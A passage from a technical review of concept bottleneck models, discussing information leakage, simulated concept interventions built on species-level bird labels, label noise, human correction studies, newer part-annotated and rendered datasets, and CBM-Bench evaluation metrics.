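| Patch 33 pixels wide | Concepts and species | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Restricting the scores to the largest patches cut the recovered accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only about 5. Much of the species information therefore came from a wider area of the image than a patch covers.

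Some of that wider view is legitimate evidence. A patch 9 pixels wide is too small to show the shape of a wing or the pattern of a whole breast, and a network limited to such patches has lower concept accuracy than always answering "absent", which is correct about 80% of the time. The patch networks also have a different design from the whole-picture network, so patch size may not be the only cause of the drop in accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

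The last row is stronger evidence of leakage. The researchers kept the design and patch size of the second row and only added the species to the training goal. The probe then recovered 55% of the species instead of 43%, while concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%. If the network had become better at detecting the attributes, both figures should have risen. The added goal seems to have changed what the network's scores mean, making them more useful for identifying species.

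Saralajew and colleagues also note that 43% is close to the 37.5% from the workers' answers, and conclude that the restricted scores carry about as much information as the annotations. This comparison mixes the two kinds of label. The network that reached 43% was trained on species labels, which could in principle identify every bird. When the same design was trained on image labels, a probe recovered only 25.2%, well below 37.5%. The match also depends on patch size, since smaller patches give much lower results.

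A separate experiment shows how little concept accuracy can reveal about such changes. In a standard CBM, a concept score depends partly on the direction of a list of internal values and partly on its length, meaning how large the values are overall. Saralajew and colleagues removed the effect of length. Concept accuracy hardly changed, going from 82.8% to 81.6%, but task accuracy collapsed from 39.8% to 3.4%. The model had been relying on the size of its internal values to tell species apart. (Both concept accuracies are barely above that of always answering "absent", so this was not a strong model to begin with.)

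### Making the bird labels incomplete

Researchers use CUB-Incomplete to test how methods cope with missing concepts. The 112 concepts in the full bird data belong to 28 groups, such as wing colour and bill shape, and CUB-Incomplete keeps seven randomly chosen groups, which contain 22 concepts. The CEM did much better than the hard CBM on this version.

Removing groups can leave several species with the same row, as removing "red bill" did for the two choughs. An independent CBM, which passes on only the labelled concepts, then has to guess between them. A hybrid CBM also has unlabelled units, which can carry other information from the photograph. In Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, the independent CBM identified 47.6% of the birds, while a hybrid CBM with 500 unlabelled units beside its 22 concepts identified 73.3%.

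CUB-Incomplete tests only one kind of incompleteness, in which attributes are deleted from the table. Its labels still come from the majority vote, so every photograph of a species has the same 22 values. In the workers' answers, however, a listed attribute can be hidden in the photograph or differ between a male and a female. A method that does well on CUB-Incomplete may not handle either case.

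### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should try to control leakage instead of eliminating it. Outside benchmarks, the labelled concepts are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can list every useful attribute in advance. A model restricted to those concepts will be inaccurate, and people are unlikely to accept much lower accuracy to get an explanation. The model therefore has to get the missing information from the image without passing it through the labelled concepts.

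The paper calls leakage "benign" if it meets two conditions. They assume that the model's internal representation consists of a part for each named concept, which a user can correct, and a remainder $R$. The remainder must supply what the concept labels leave out:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

For the choughs, this would be bill colour. The other condition is that information about a named concept is stored only in that concept's own part of the model. If the remainder also recorded leg colour, correcting "black legs" would leave the old information there.

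To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga sets all the concepts to their true labels during training and penalises the model if it still predicts the wrong category. The hybrid CBM with 73.3% accuracy, which was trained this way, ranked images by concept almost as well as the independent CBM (93.7% against 93.9%, where guessing gives 50%). The two models also relied on similar concepts. On average, 4.3 of the five units with the largest weights for a species were the same in both, compared with 4.5 for two independent CBMs trained from different random starting points. A hybrid CBM trained without the penalty shared only 2.0.

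Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that common measures give no clear reason to call the leaky model less interpretable, which is a fair challenge to researchers who use those measures. But the five largest weights are a poor guide to the combined effect of 500 unlabelled units, each of which could have a small weight. The hybrid model's 26-point advantage must come largely from unlabelled information. A user who compared its concept scores for a chough and an alpine chough might find no difference, and would be unable to explain why the model named them correctly.

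According to the paper, a strictly limited model could not explain the difference either, and would often be wrong as well. That is a good reason to prefer the leaky model when accuracy matters most. As a compromise, Havasi and colleagues send the extra information through a separate channel of unnamed yes-or-no concepts. The model can predict with or without this channel, so a user can at least see how much a prediction depends on it.

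Incompleteness is a weaker justification for leakage on the standard bird test. The full set of 112 species-level attribute labels contains all the information needed for the task, so a model needs extra information only because it predicts those labels imperfectly. The justification is much stronger for image-level labels, where Saralajew and colleagues agree that some of the extra accuracy may be legitimate.

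The two conditions for benign leakage concern only how much the extra information reveals about the category and where the model stores it, so the information could come from anywhere in the image. A remainder that recorded the forest behind a chough could satisfy them as well as one that recorded its bill, if the forest predicted the species equally well. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a real danger but treats them as a problem for neural networks in general. But whether the unnamed information describes the bill or the forest matters a great deal to someone using a concept-based model to understand a prediction.

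## Interventions and what correcting a concept means with these labels

Unnamed information in a concept bottleneck model (CBM) would matter less if users could correct the named concepts and reliably get a better prediction. Many papers on CBMs therefore report how much accuracy rises after corrections. In most of the bird experiments, however, a program makes the corrections by reading them from the species labels.

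### The first simulated corrections

The bird simulation by Koh and colleagues, which uses an oracle in place of an expert, has four steps for each test photograph:

1. Pick a group of related concepts at random, such as all the wing colours.
2. Look up the species labels for the whole group, since a person would simply name the wing's colour instead of answering yes or no for each option.
3. Replace the model's scores for that group.
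4. Recompute the species, then move on to another group.

The third step is awkward for sequential and joint models because their final layer takes raw scores, which can be any number, instead of probabilities between 0 and 1. Koh and colleagues therefore set a "present" concept to the 95th percentile of its scores on the training photographs, and an "absent" one to the 5th percentile. If 95% of the scores for "black wing" are below 4.2, correcting the concept to "present" sets its score to 4.2. This may work poorly for rare concepts. The rarest belong to ten of the 200 species, or 5%, so their 95th percentile could lie near the border between the scores for absent and present.

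Corrections improved the independent model most, although a large gain required correcting several groups. The sequential model gained less, and the joint model, which had the lowest error before corrections, did not improve. Koh and colleagues partly blame the percentile method. When they trained a joint model that passes on probabilities instead, its initial error was higher (22.4% against 19.9%), but corrections helped it more. The independent model also benefits because its final layer learns from the same species labels that the oracle supplies.

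Koh and colleagues call these results "optimistic" because they depend on the assumptions that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same concept values. The second assumption also changes the information a correction provides to the model.

### From 200 species to one

Suppose the oracle has corrected a set of concepts $S$ for a bird of species $y$. The species whose labels still fit are

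$$R(S) = \{\, s : \bar{c}_{sa} = \bar{c}_{ya} \text{ for every } a \in S \,\}$$

where $\bar{c}_{sa}$ is the label of species $s$ for attribute $a$, as before. The correct species always fits, and each further group can only shrink the list. Since all 200 species have different labels, correcting all 112 concepts leaves only the correct one. Nothing in the formula depends on the photograph.

The table shows this process for a photograph of a female red-winged blackbird, a species whose labels describe the male. The species counts are made up.

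| Group corrected | Oracle's answer | Species left | Answer from a person looking at the bird | Species left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 200 | | 200 |
| Wing colour | Black | 60 | Brown | 70 |
| Breast pattern | Solid | 35 | Striped | 20 |
| Belly colour | Black | 12 | Buff | 8 |
| Bill shape | Cone | 1 | Cone | 3 |

The oracle reaches the right species by giving three false descriptions of the bird. The person describes the bird correctly but is left with three other species, probably sparrows, because the answer "brown" rules out the red-winged blackbird. A real final layer weights the evidence instead of eliminating species, so one such answer might not be decisive, but it would still count against the right species.

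For a male in full view, the oracle's answers match those a careful person would give, and using them to identify the species is legitimate. They become a problem when the label and the picture differ. Checking that a part is visible doesn't solve this, because Saralajew and colleagues found that the species labels contradict about 16% of the answers that workers marked "definitely".

Shin and colleagues found that correcting every concept reduced the error on the birds to 0%. On SkinCon, a set of skin photographs with concept labels from dermatologists, about 29% of predictions were still wrong. Any final layer that has learned the 200 sets of labels could match the bird result even if every photograph were blank.

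Recent papers still describe similar tests as human intervention. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests a model that classifies birds from captions. The test adds the correct species' top-ranked concept to each caption, which requires already knowing the species. Adding the concept raised accuracy from 41.7% to 55.5% on the 20 species the model most often got wrong.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that correcting concepts raised accuracy on all the test birds from 76.5% to 83.2%. When the researchers shuffled which concept each correction applied to, accuracy fell to 53.5%, so the gain does not come from just raising some scores. But shuffling also stops the corrections from identifying the species, so this control cannot show whether the original corrections helped by describing the picture or by hinting at the species.

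### What to do about hidden parts

To keep the simulation realistic, Koh and colleagues correct only the model's scores for visible parts. Their main text implies that the model keeps its own scores for hidden parts, but according to their appendix, the program sets those scores to 0. The two treatments can give different results. In the crow example from the start of the report, the legs are behind a branch, and the model chooses the bird with the smaller total difference.

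| Treatment of "black legs" | Score | Difference from crow | Difference from chough | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model's score | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | Chough |
| Use the species label | 1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | Crow |
| Set to zero | 0 | 1.9 | 0.5 | Chough |

Setting the score for "black legs" to zero marks the legs as not black, when the user knows only that they are out of sight. Shin and colleagues measured the effect on bird photographs for which a model had already predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. Setting hidden concepts to zero raised the error to more than seven times its original level.

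They advise against the practice. It also means that the original bird curves may be too pessimistic in one respect, as well as optimistic in the ways Koh and colleagues acknowledge. Keeping the model's score is safer, but a standard CBM still can't take "I can't see the legs" as an input.

### Which concept to correct first

Correcting concepts in random order wastes many questions. Shin and colleagues compared several alternatives, including correcting the most uncertain concept first. For a score $p$ between 0 and 1, they measure uncertainty by the entropy

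$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

which is highest at 0.5. On the birds, halving the error took 43 corrections in random order but only 12 when the most uncertain concepts came first. When each correction covered a whole group, it took 11 groups in random order and 7 in order of uncertainty.

This does reduce the work, but species labels probably favour the method. If a model gives a crow and a chough equal probability, its scores may be close to 0.5 for exactly the concepts that distinguish them. Correcting those concepts is then the quickest way to identify the species.

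A user may also be asked about attributes they can't see. In the crow photograph, the scores are 0.9 for black wings (entropy 0.47), 0.4 for black legs (0.97), 0.7 for red bill (0.88) and 0.1 for red breast (0.47). The first question would be about the legs, which have the highest entropy but are hidden. An oracle with species labels would answer "black" and fix the prediction, while a person would have to skip to the bill.

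### Corrections that make a bird fit its species

Shin and colleagues also argue that majority voting can be unfair to unusual members of a category. Most of the dataset's black terns have black underparts, but some have white ones. Majority voting labels the underparts as black for the whole species. The model then tends to identify a black tern with white underparts correctly only if it wrongly predicts black underparts, and an intervention helps only if it changes "white" to "black".

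Shin and colleagues imagine applying the same procedure to a model that predicts people's occupations from photographs and uses race as a concept. If most physicians in the data were white, majority voting would label all of them white, and the model might identify an Asian person as a physician only after mislabelling their race. They admit the example may be exaggerated, but the mechanism is the same as for the terns.

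Voting remains attractive because it makes the task easier. In synthetic data, more variation within a category increased the error both before and after corrections, but this variation is what a user would most need the model to handle.

### Graded answers from people

Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, replaced the oracle's answers with people's. They started with the certainty scores in the original bird dataset, which are hard to turn into probabilities. A worker who chose "dagger" for the bill shape and marked the answer "probably" might have been 70% or 90% sure, and might have been hesitating between two shapes or among all of them. How much the corrections helped depended on the probability the researchers assigned to "probably" and on how they divided the rest among the other shapes.

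Corrections based on the average answers for a species worked much better than those based on an individual worker's answers. Averaging removes some mistakes but also adds information about the species, and the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

Collins and colleagues then collected a new dataset, CUB-S, from 89 people recruited online. Each person answered all 28 attribute questions for two test photographs, which gave 4,984 answers. For each question, they selected the plausible options and dragged bars to show how likely each one was. About half of the photographs were ones the models usually got wrong.

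The researchers later fed the participants' answers to concept embedding models (CEMs) as corrections; the participants did not use a model themselves. Some answers fixed a wrong prediction, while others made a right prediction wrong. Training on uncertain labels reduced the damage but did not remove it.

People made mistakes, and those who labelled the same photograph often disagreed, especially about wing shape and pattern. They also tended to give probabilities that were too high for likely options and too low for unlikely ones. But Collins and colleagues judged the answers against species averages, which they warn are not definitive, so someone who correctly described a female blackbird could count as mistaken.

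People also gave substantial probability to attributes outside the usual 112, which a user of a standard bird CBM has no way to enter.

### Noise added on purpose

In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of labelling errors by adding some to the bird labels and to Animals with Attributes 2. They flipped each concept label with a fixed probability, independently for each photograph. With the same probability, they also replaced the photograph's category with a different one chosen at random. Noise in the concept labels alone did almost as much damage as noise in both the concept and category labels.

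The table shows the results for independent CBMs. In the third row, the researchers corrected every concept at test time.

| Share of labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, concept accuracy | 96.5% | 93.8% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 85.4% |
| Birds, task accuracy | 74.3% | 57.7% | 50.3% | 23.3% | 4.0% |
| Birds, task accuracy with all concepts corrected | 99.8% | 98.4% | 95.7% | 89.4% | 53.1% |
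| Animals, concept accuracy | 78.5% | 78.4% | 78.1% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| Animals, task accuracy | 86.5% | 85.5% | 82.3% | 77.1% | 41.9% |

At the highest noise level, the bird model still predicted 85% of concepts correctly but almost never identified the species. Correcting every concept restored only about half of the predictions, because the final layer had also learned from noisy labels. Models trained on clean labels could tolerate a few wrong corrections, but wrong corrections did much more harm to models trained on noisy labels.

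Noise reduced accuracy more for some concepts than for others. Park and colleagues call a concept "susceptible" if its accuracy falls by more than the average. About 23% of the bird concepts were susceptible, and at 40% noise the model's accuracy was 39.6% on these concepts, compared with 98.6% on the others. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the prediction were all susceptible.

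Park and colleagues suggest that susceptible concepts have more ambiguous meanings. The rarity of "present" labels may be at least as important. If a share $\pi$ of the true labels is "present" and the flipping probability is $\gamma$, the share of "present" labels that are still correct is

$$\frac{\pi(1-\gamma)}{\pi(1-\gamma) + (1-\pi)\gamma}$$

About a fifth of the bird labels are "present". With 20% noise, only half of the "present" labels are correct, or 17% for a concept found in ten species. A model that learns little from such labels may default to predicting "absent", which would make it right about most attributes that a species lacks but wrong about many that it has. The accuracies of 98.6% for absent attributes and 39.6% for present ones fit this pattern.

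The researchers propose two remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation changes how the model learns, by looking for weights $w$ that still work well after a small disturbance $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_w \max_{\lVert \varepsilon \rVert \le \rho} L(w + \varepsilon)$$

Here $L$ is the training error and $\rho$ limits the size of the disturbance. Training this way raised task accuracy on the birds from 50.3% to 54.2% at 20% noise. It helped about as much without noise (from 74.3% to 79.0%), so it seems to improve training in general rather than specifically correct for bad labels.

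The other remedy is to correct the most uncertain concepts first. At 20% noise, using both remedies with ten corrections gave 85.1% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for ordinary training with ten random corrections. At 40% noise, the same combination of remedies and corrections gave 12.4%.

Joint training gave very different results. At 40% noise, a joint CBM still identified 50.1% of the birds, but its concept accuracy was 57.3%, far below the roughly 80% achieved by always answering "absent". It kept much of its task accuracy by using concept scores that no longer matched their names, so a user could hardly correct those scores meaningfully.

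Independent flips also differ from real errors. With about 24 training photographs per species, another majority vote would restore nearly all the labels at 20% noise, but it could not correct a mistake that most workers share. The table therefore shows how sensitive CBMs can be to label noise, but it does not reliably indicate how much the workers' actual mistakes matter.

In a smaller experiment in the same work, Park and colleagues tested errors that are the same for a whole species. They asked ChatGPT to fill in the 112 attributes for every species, and its answers agreed with the dataset's labels only 21.8% of the time. Agreement this low suggests that the researchers counted mainly attributes marked "present". A CBM trained on these answers still identified 68.5% of the birds, 5.8 percentage points fewer than one trained on the usual labels.

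Labels that are the same for every photograph of a species can help identify it even when many of them are wrong. Taking corrections from ChatGPT's table would probably raise accuracy too. With such labels, the gain from interventions measures how well the final layer identifies a species from part of its row in the class-attribute table, whether or not that row describes the bird in the picture.

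### When people make the corrections

Few studies have let people correct a model's concepts themselves. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 12 people with dermatology expertise each diagnose ten skin photographs with a CBM's help. Another 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with a model's advice.

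The experts changed 93 concept values, which altered the model's diagnosis only 14 times. Their changes mostly maintained or improved concept accuracy but generally did not make the diagnoses more accurate. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model and the experts relied on different concepts. The concepts may also have been insufficient for the diagnosis, since Shin and colleagues found many errors on similar skin data even after correcting every concept. In the Blackjack study, corrections helped or did no harm when the model was deliberately poor, but not when it was accurate.

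In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 342 participants to tell Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows in ten photographs from the bird dataset. The model's prediction was right for eight of the ten. The researchers used only six concepts. To avoid confusing participants with species labels that did not fit the picture, they chose photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible and checked the labels by hand.

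| Help from the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Predicted species | 79% |
| Predicted species and concepts | 82% |
| Predicted species and concepts that the user can change | 83% |

Both groups that saw the concepts did significantly better than the group without help, but being able to change the concepts added no clear benefit. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Those who did scored 86%, significantly more than people who saw only the predicted species, though this may be because they were more motivated. In a second study by Bogani and colleagues, on recognising fraudulent emails, changing the concepts did not improve accuracy. The email concepts, such as "time pressure", were more open to interpretation.

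The participants behaved very differently from an oracle, changing 33% of the sparrow concepts that the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. At these rates, people fix more concepts than they spoil only if the model gets more than about 13% of them wrong. The usual bird CBM's predictions differ from only about 3% of its labels, so the same behaviour would fix about 10 of every 1,000 concept scores and spoil about 49. This is only a rough warning, because some of the changes may have been experiments, as seems to be true of nearly half of the dermatology experts' changes.

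A simulated gain is more likely to carry over to users if the corrections come from labels for the individual image, the user can see the relevant evidence, and the model can leave a concept uncorrected when the user can't see that evidence. The simulation should also include realistic mistakes and missed errors. The knee X-rays meet the first condition because they have image-level labels. Koh and colleagues found that correcting two concepts reduced the typical error in the arthritis grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of those corrections came from a single radiologist's readings, so they are closer to what a real user could supply. But Koh and colleagues say that confirming the benefit would require careful studies with people.

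## Newer datasets and test protocols

Few image datasets have concept labels that specialists recorded for each image, as the knee X-rays do. Researchers have therefore tried other ways to test whether a model uses the evidence its concept names suggest. Each improves on the converted bird labels in one respect but has its own drawback.

| Approach | What it improves | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with outlined parts | Labels describe the individual picture, and outlines show where the evidence is | The parts may reveal little about the category |
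| Rendered images | The researcher controls every part and can remove it | The pictures are artificial and no label is debatable |
| Labels from AI models | Almost any photograph can have labels for any concept | The labels contain errors that the tested model may share |
| New human labels for the birds | Labels would match the pictures and reveal disagreement | Scores would no longer be comparable with earlier ones |

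### Photographs with outlined parts

PartImageNet and Pascal-Part are collections of photographs with an outline around each labelled part of an object. Alshami and colleagues use both in CBM-Bench and treat each part as a concept. Each photograph is labelled separately, so photographs of the same class can have different labels. For example, 6,059 of PartImageNet's training photographs show the head of a four-legged animal, but only 2,202 show a tail.

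PartImageNet has 158 classes but only 40 parts, in 11 groups such as birds, reptiles and cars. All four-legged animals share the same four concepts (head, body, foot and tail), so these concepts cannot distinguish one species from another. A classifier given the true part labels identifies only about 12% of the photographs correctly.

Pascal-Part, by contrast, has 89 parts for only 20 kinds of object, the same 20 that aPascal covers. Alshami and colleagues kept only its 4,737 photographs with a single annotated object, because a second object could make it unclear which one a concept score came from. This makes the test easier to interpret but excludes scenes such as a rider on a motorbike.

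The table gives task accuracy for several models on these datasets and the birds.

| Model | Birds | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 73% | 77% | 89% |
| Standard (soft) CBM | 70% | 71% | 80% |
| CEM | 73% | 75% | 81% |
| Three hard CBMs | 72–73% | 9–10% | 52–70% |

The choice of model hardly matters on the bird images. On PartImageNet, however, the hard concept bottleneck models (CBMs) fail, while the soft CBM is right almost six times as often as a classifier given the true part labels. Most of the soft CBM's accuracy must therefore come from information that the part names do not express. Label noise, a possible explanation for a similar gap on the bird images, is a weak one here because even a perfectly graded score for "head" should not reveal the species.

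Concept accuracy does not reveal the problem, because every model in the table scores 98–99% on PartImageNet. A typical photograph shows only about three of the 40 parts, so always answering "absent" would score about 92%. From the number of training photographs that show each part, we estimate that a program could score about 98.6% by recognising only the group and listing the parts that most photographs of that group show, without checking whether a particular animal's tail was visible.

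Image-level labels therefore don't prevent look-up if the concepts mostly identify a broad group. A more informative score would measure how often the model is right about the tail in photographs of four-legged animals only. A model that always answered "absent" would then score about 64%.

RIVAL-10 has about 26,000 photographs in ten classes that correspond to those of CIFAR-10, with labels and outlines for 18 attributes. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use RIVAL-10 and the bird dataset to test whether a concept bottleneck makes predictions more stable. They switch some concepts on or off in an image generator that has its own concept layer, then check whether the prediction changes.

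On the bird images, predictions from a post-hoc CBM changed more often than those from an ordinary classifier at every strength tested. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference with five switched concepts remained statistically significant. On RIVAL-10, both models' predictions almost never changed, so the results there do not show which is more stable.

Zhang and colleagues used only generated images on which the two models initially agreed, which excludes many difficult cases. Their test also depends on the generator, because switching a concept may not change the picture exactly as intended.

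### Rendered birds with removable parts

FunnyBirds, which Hesse and colleagues released in 2023, consists of computer-generated, cartoon-like birds assembled from interchangeable parts, such as beaks, wings and tails. The program that draws each bird also records where each part is, so the labels contain no annotation errors.

To remove a tail, a researcher renders the same scene again without it. The background appears where the tail was, and the rest of the bird stays the same. To replace the tail, the researcher renders the scene with another one from the set. If $x$ is the original picture and $x_{\setminus p}$ is the picture without part $p$, the effect of the part on a score $g_j$ is

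$$\Delta_{jp} = g_j(x) - g_j(x_{\setminus p})$$

Raman and colleagues used the same test of grounding on bird photographs, but they had to cover the parts with black patches, which are unusual objects that might themselves affect the model. A bird rendered without a tail needs no patch. It may still be unlike anything in the training data if the model was trained only on complete birds, but researchers can include incomplete ones in training.

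Rendered birds are less realistic than photographs. Real feathers can be between red and rufous, a wing can be half in shadow, and young birds can differ from adults, whereas each rendered part is one of the available part models. Good results on rendered birds therefore don't show that a model can handle the ambiguity of photographs. The CBM that Raman and colleagues tested used the right positions for triangles and squares but not for real birds.

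Each FunnyBirds class is also a fixed combination of parts. On unedited images, a model can recognise the class from the beak and infer the tail, so the useful evidence comes from the edited images. SUB applies the same idea to more realistic images, but its image generator sometimes produces the wrong attribute.

### Labels from language and vision-language models

AI models can label photographs for concepts that nobody has annotated. Vandenhirtz and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10, using the 143 concepts that GPT-3 had produced for *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*. For photograph $x_i$ and a concept with description $t_j$, CLIP compares the picture with the description and with its negation:

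$$c_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{sim}(x_i, t_j) > \text{sim}(x_i, \text{not } t_j) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Their models matched 85–86% of these labels on test photographs. This measures agreement with CLIP, and agreement with people could be much lower.

There is an indirect reason to doubt the labels. Vandenhirtz and colleagues also report the Jaccard index, which is the number of concepts present in both the prediction and the label, divided by the number present in either. For their hard CBM, concept accuracy is 85.5% and the index is 81.5%. If $a$ is the share of image-concept pairs where both say "present", and the index pools all pairs, then

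$$\frac{a}{a + 0.145} = 0.815$$

which gives $a \approx 0.64$. CLIP must therefore have marked at least 64% of the concepts as present, or about 92 of the 143 in a typical photograph. That is hard to believe for a list written to describe ten categories as different as frogs and lorries. (The same calculation for the birds gives at least 17%, which fits the known share of about a fifth.)

Kazmierczak and colleagues tested CLIP more directly by comparing its average scores for sets of images with and without a concept. The set without the concept scored higher in 50% of comparisons for the bird images, the rate expected from guessing, and in 40% for both ImageNet photographs and architectural monuments. These failure rates are for sets of images, so they do not mean that 40–50% of individual labels are wrong. They also come from difficult cases, in which a concept is typical of a class but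 missing from some of its photographs.

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of CBM that learn from machine labels. They gave every model the concept list from the expert annotations, so a poorly chosen vocabulary could not explain differences from the expert labels. They found that machine labels can still differ considerably from expert ones, depending on the task. Task accuracy and concept quality were not strongly related, and models could make correct predictions from poor concepts.

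Debole and colleagues also measured leakage by training two classifiers to predict the category, one from the true concept labels and the other from the model's concept scores. They started with the concepts least related to the category and gradually added more. True labels for irrelevant concepts should be of little use, so if the classifier trained on scores does much better, the scores contain other information about the category.

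This comparison needs human labels, because the evaluation is circular if CLIP also supplies the test labels. Suppose CLIP marks "tail" as present in every photograph of a dog, even when the tail is hidden. A CBM that learned from CLIP can repeat the mistake and score 100%, while a model that correctly marks hidden tails as absent loses points. Using a different AI model for the test labels helps only if its errors are different, and models trained on similar captioned pictures may well have learned the same associations.

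Having people check about 1,000 randomly chosen labels would make such results easier to interpret, since that is enough to estimate the overall error rate to within roughly three percentage points. Rare concepts would need separate samples, because a random sample would contain few of their "present" labels.

People's judgements can also reveal problems with automatic scores. Alshami and colleagues asked 45 participants whether the image regions behind a discovered concept had one meaning or several. A score based on visual similarity correlated with their answers at 0.51, compared with 0.18 for one based on a vision-language model's descriptions.

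### The five properties in CBM-Bench

For models trained on labelled concepts, CBM-Bench covers spatial grounding, leakage, purity, output completeness and semantic coherence. It measures leakage with the formula given in the discussion of task accuracy.

One test of spatial grounding starts with an attribution map, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to a concept score. If $A_k(x)_q$ is the contribution of pixel $q$ to concept $k$, and $M_k(x)_q$ is 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside it, the score is

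$$\text{EPG}_k(x) = \frac{\sum_q M_k(x)_q \max(A_k(x)_q, 0)}{\sum_q \max(A_k(x)_q, 0)}$$

The energy pointing game (EPG) score is the share of positive attribution that falls inside the region. A map that spread attribution evenly over the picture would score the share of the picture that the region covers. The table compares this baseline, estimated from average region sizes, with the range of scores for six models under three attribution methods.

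| Images | Even spread | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | About 0.12 | 0.26–0.40 | 0.53–0.68 | 0.22–0.29 |
| PartImageNet | About 0.07 | 0.11–0.17 | 0.20–0.23 | 0.11–0.12 |
| Pascal-Part | About 0.05 | 0.06–0.07 | 0.08–0.10 | 0.05–0.06 |

On Pascal-Part, two of the three methods score hardly better than an even spread would. The scores for birds look much better, but the bird regions that Alshami and colleagues describe outline the whole bird, so the test seems to measure only whether the evidence comes from the bird or the background. A model that used the head to predict leg colour would probably do well on it.

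The attribution method also affects which model ranks highest. On the birds, the input × gradient ranking was almost uncorrelated with the other two (−0.03 for both). A small lead on this score is therefore poor evidence that one model is better grounded than another. SUB needs no attribution map, and the six models tested on it detected the new attribute in only 28–34% of cases.

Purity measures whether each labelled concept matches one predicted concept much better than any other. It uses the variation of information, which adds up how uncertain each of two variables remains once the other is known. For labelled concept $C_i^*$ and predicted concept $\tilde{C}_j$,

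$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + H(C_i^* \mid \tilde{C}_j) + H(\tilde{C}_j \mid C_i^*)}, \qquad \text{Purity} = \frac{(b_1 - s_1) + \dots + (b_K - s_K)}{K}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, $K$ is the number of concepts, and $b_i$ and $s_i$ are the best and second-best values of $A_{ij}$ for labelled concept $i$. Hard CBMs had higher purity than soft ones on all three datasets.

Purity also depends heavily on the labels. If two concepts have the same label in every image, even a perfect model gets zero for both, because the second-best match is as good as the best. Rare concepts also lower the score. A perfect model scores 0.67 (with entropy in bits) for two independent concepts that are each present in half of the images, but 0.22 if each is present in only 2%, because the labels then agree on "absent" most of the time. Purity is therefore more useful for comparing models on one dataset than for comparing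 datasets.

Output completeness is a property of the model, unlike the label completeness discussed earlier. The test removes concepts from the bottleneck, starting with those that most affect the correct category, and averages task accuracy over the removals. On the bird images, the average was 0.10 for the standard CBM and 0.47 for the concept embedding model (CEM). The CEM keeps more of its accuracy without its most important concepts because the relevant information is spread over many of them. An explanation that lists only a few concepts will therefore leave out much of what the CEM uses.

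Semantic coherence measures whether a concept draws on similar-looking evidence in different images. Scores were 46–52% on the birds, 42–45% on PartImageNet and 34–40% on Pascal-Part. Alshami and colleagues point out that a model can be consistently wrong, for example by using the whole object every time, so a high score needs to be backed by a test of whether the evidence is in the right place.

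They also combine three of the measurements into a heuristic "intervention risk", the sum of leakage, one minus EPG and one minus purity. This score cannot replace a study of interventions because it involves no actual corrections, it still relies on whole-bird regions, and its purity term is sensitive to rare labels.

### Four results to report beside task accuracy

Saralajew and colleagues recommend four additions to the usual results:

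1. The accuracy of a separate classifier that predicts the category from the frozen concept scores, and how far it falls below the model's own accuracy. They call this difference the bypass gap.
2. The amount of category information in any internal concept vectors, such as those of a CEM.
3. The accuracy of a classifier that receives only the human concept labels.
4. For models with spatial concept maps, a check of where the evidence for each concept is, or of what happens when someone hides it.

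In their own results for CEMs, the first two revealed category information in the vectors that was missing from the visible scores.

The classifier that receives human labels needs image-level labels, because species labels would always let it score 100%. Its score with image-level labels can be very informative, as with its 12% on PartImageNet.

A small bypass gap does not guarantee grounding either, because the model may base its scores on the wrong part of the image. Only the fourth addition tests whether a score for "black legs" depends on the part of the image showing the legs.

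### What relabelling the birds would cost

New image-level labels would address many of these problems directly. The cost reasoning in *COCO Attributes* helps to estimate the price. Patterson and Hays calculated that one answer for each of 200 attributes on 180,000 objects would cost

$$\frac{180{,}000 \times 200}{50} \times \$0.084 = \$60{,}480$$

with 50 labels per task and 8.4 cents per task, including Amazon's fee. Asking about only the likeliest tenth would cost $6,048.

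The bird dataset is much smaller. At the same rate, labelling all 11,788 photographs three times would cost about $6,700 for the usual 112 attributes, or about $18,500 for all 312. These are 2016 prices for quick work by non-experts, and birdwatchers would cost more. If three birdwatchers labelled the 5,794 test photographs at half the speed of the aPascal/aYahoo workers, the work would take about 710 hours in total and cost roughly $21,000 at $30 an hour.

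Asking only about the most likely attributes, as in *COCO Attributes*, would reduce the cost but is a poor fit for this purpose. On average, about 20 of the 196 possible questions were enough to find 80% of an object's attributes. Patterson and Hays treated the attributes they hadn't asked about as absent when training classifiers, which makes the missed ones false negatives. For a female red-winged blackbird, the first questions would probably be about the male's features.

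Price alone therefore doesn't explain why researchers keep using the old labels. Comparability is probably a stronger reason, since with new labels they would have to retrain and retest earlier models. Image-level labels also tend to produce lower scores, which makes them less attractive to someone presenting a new method.

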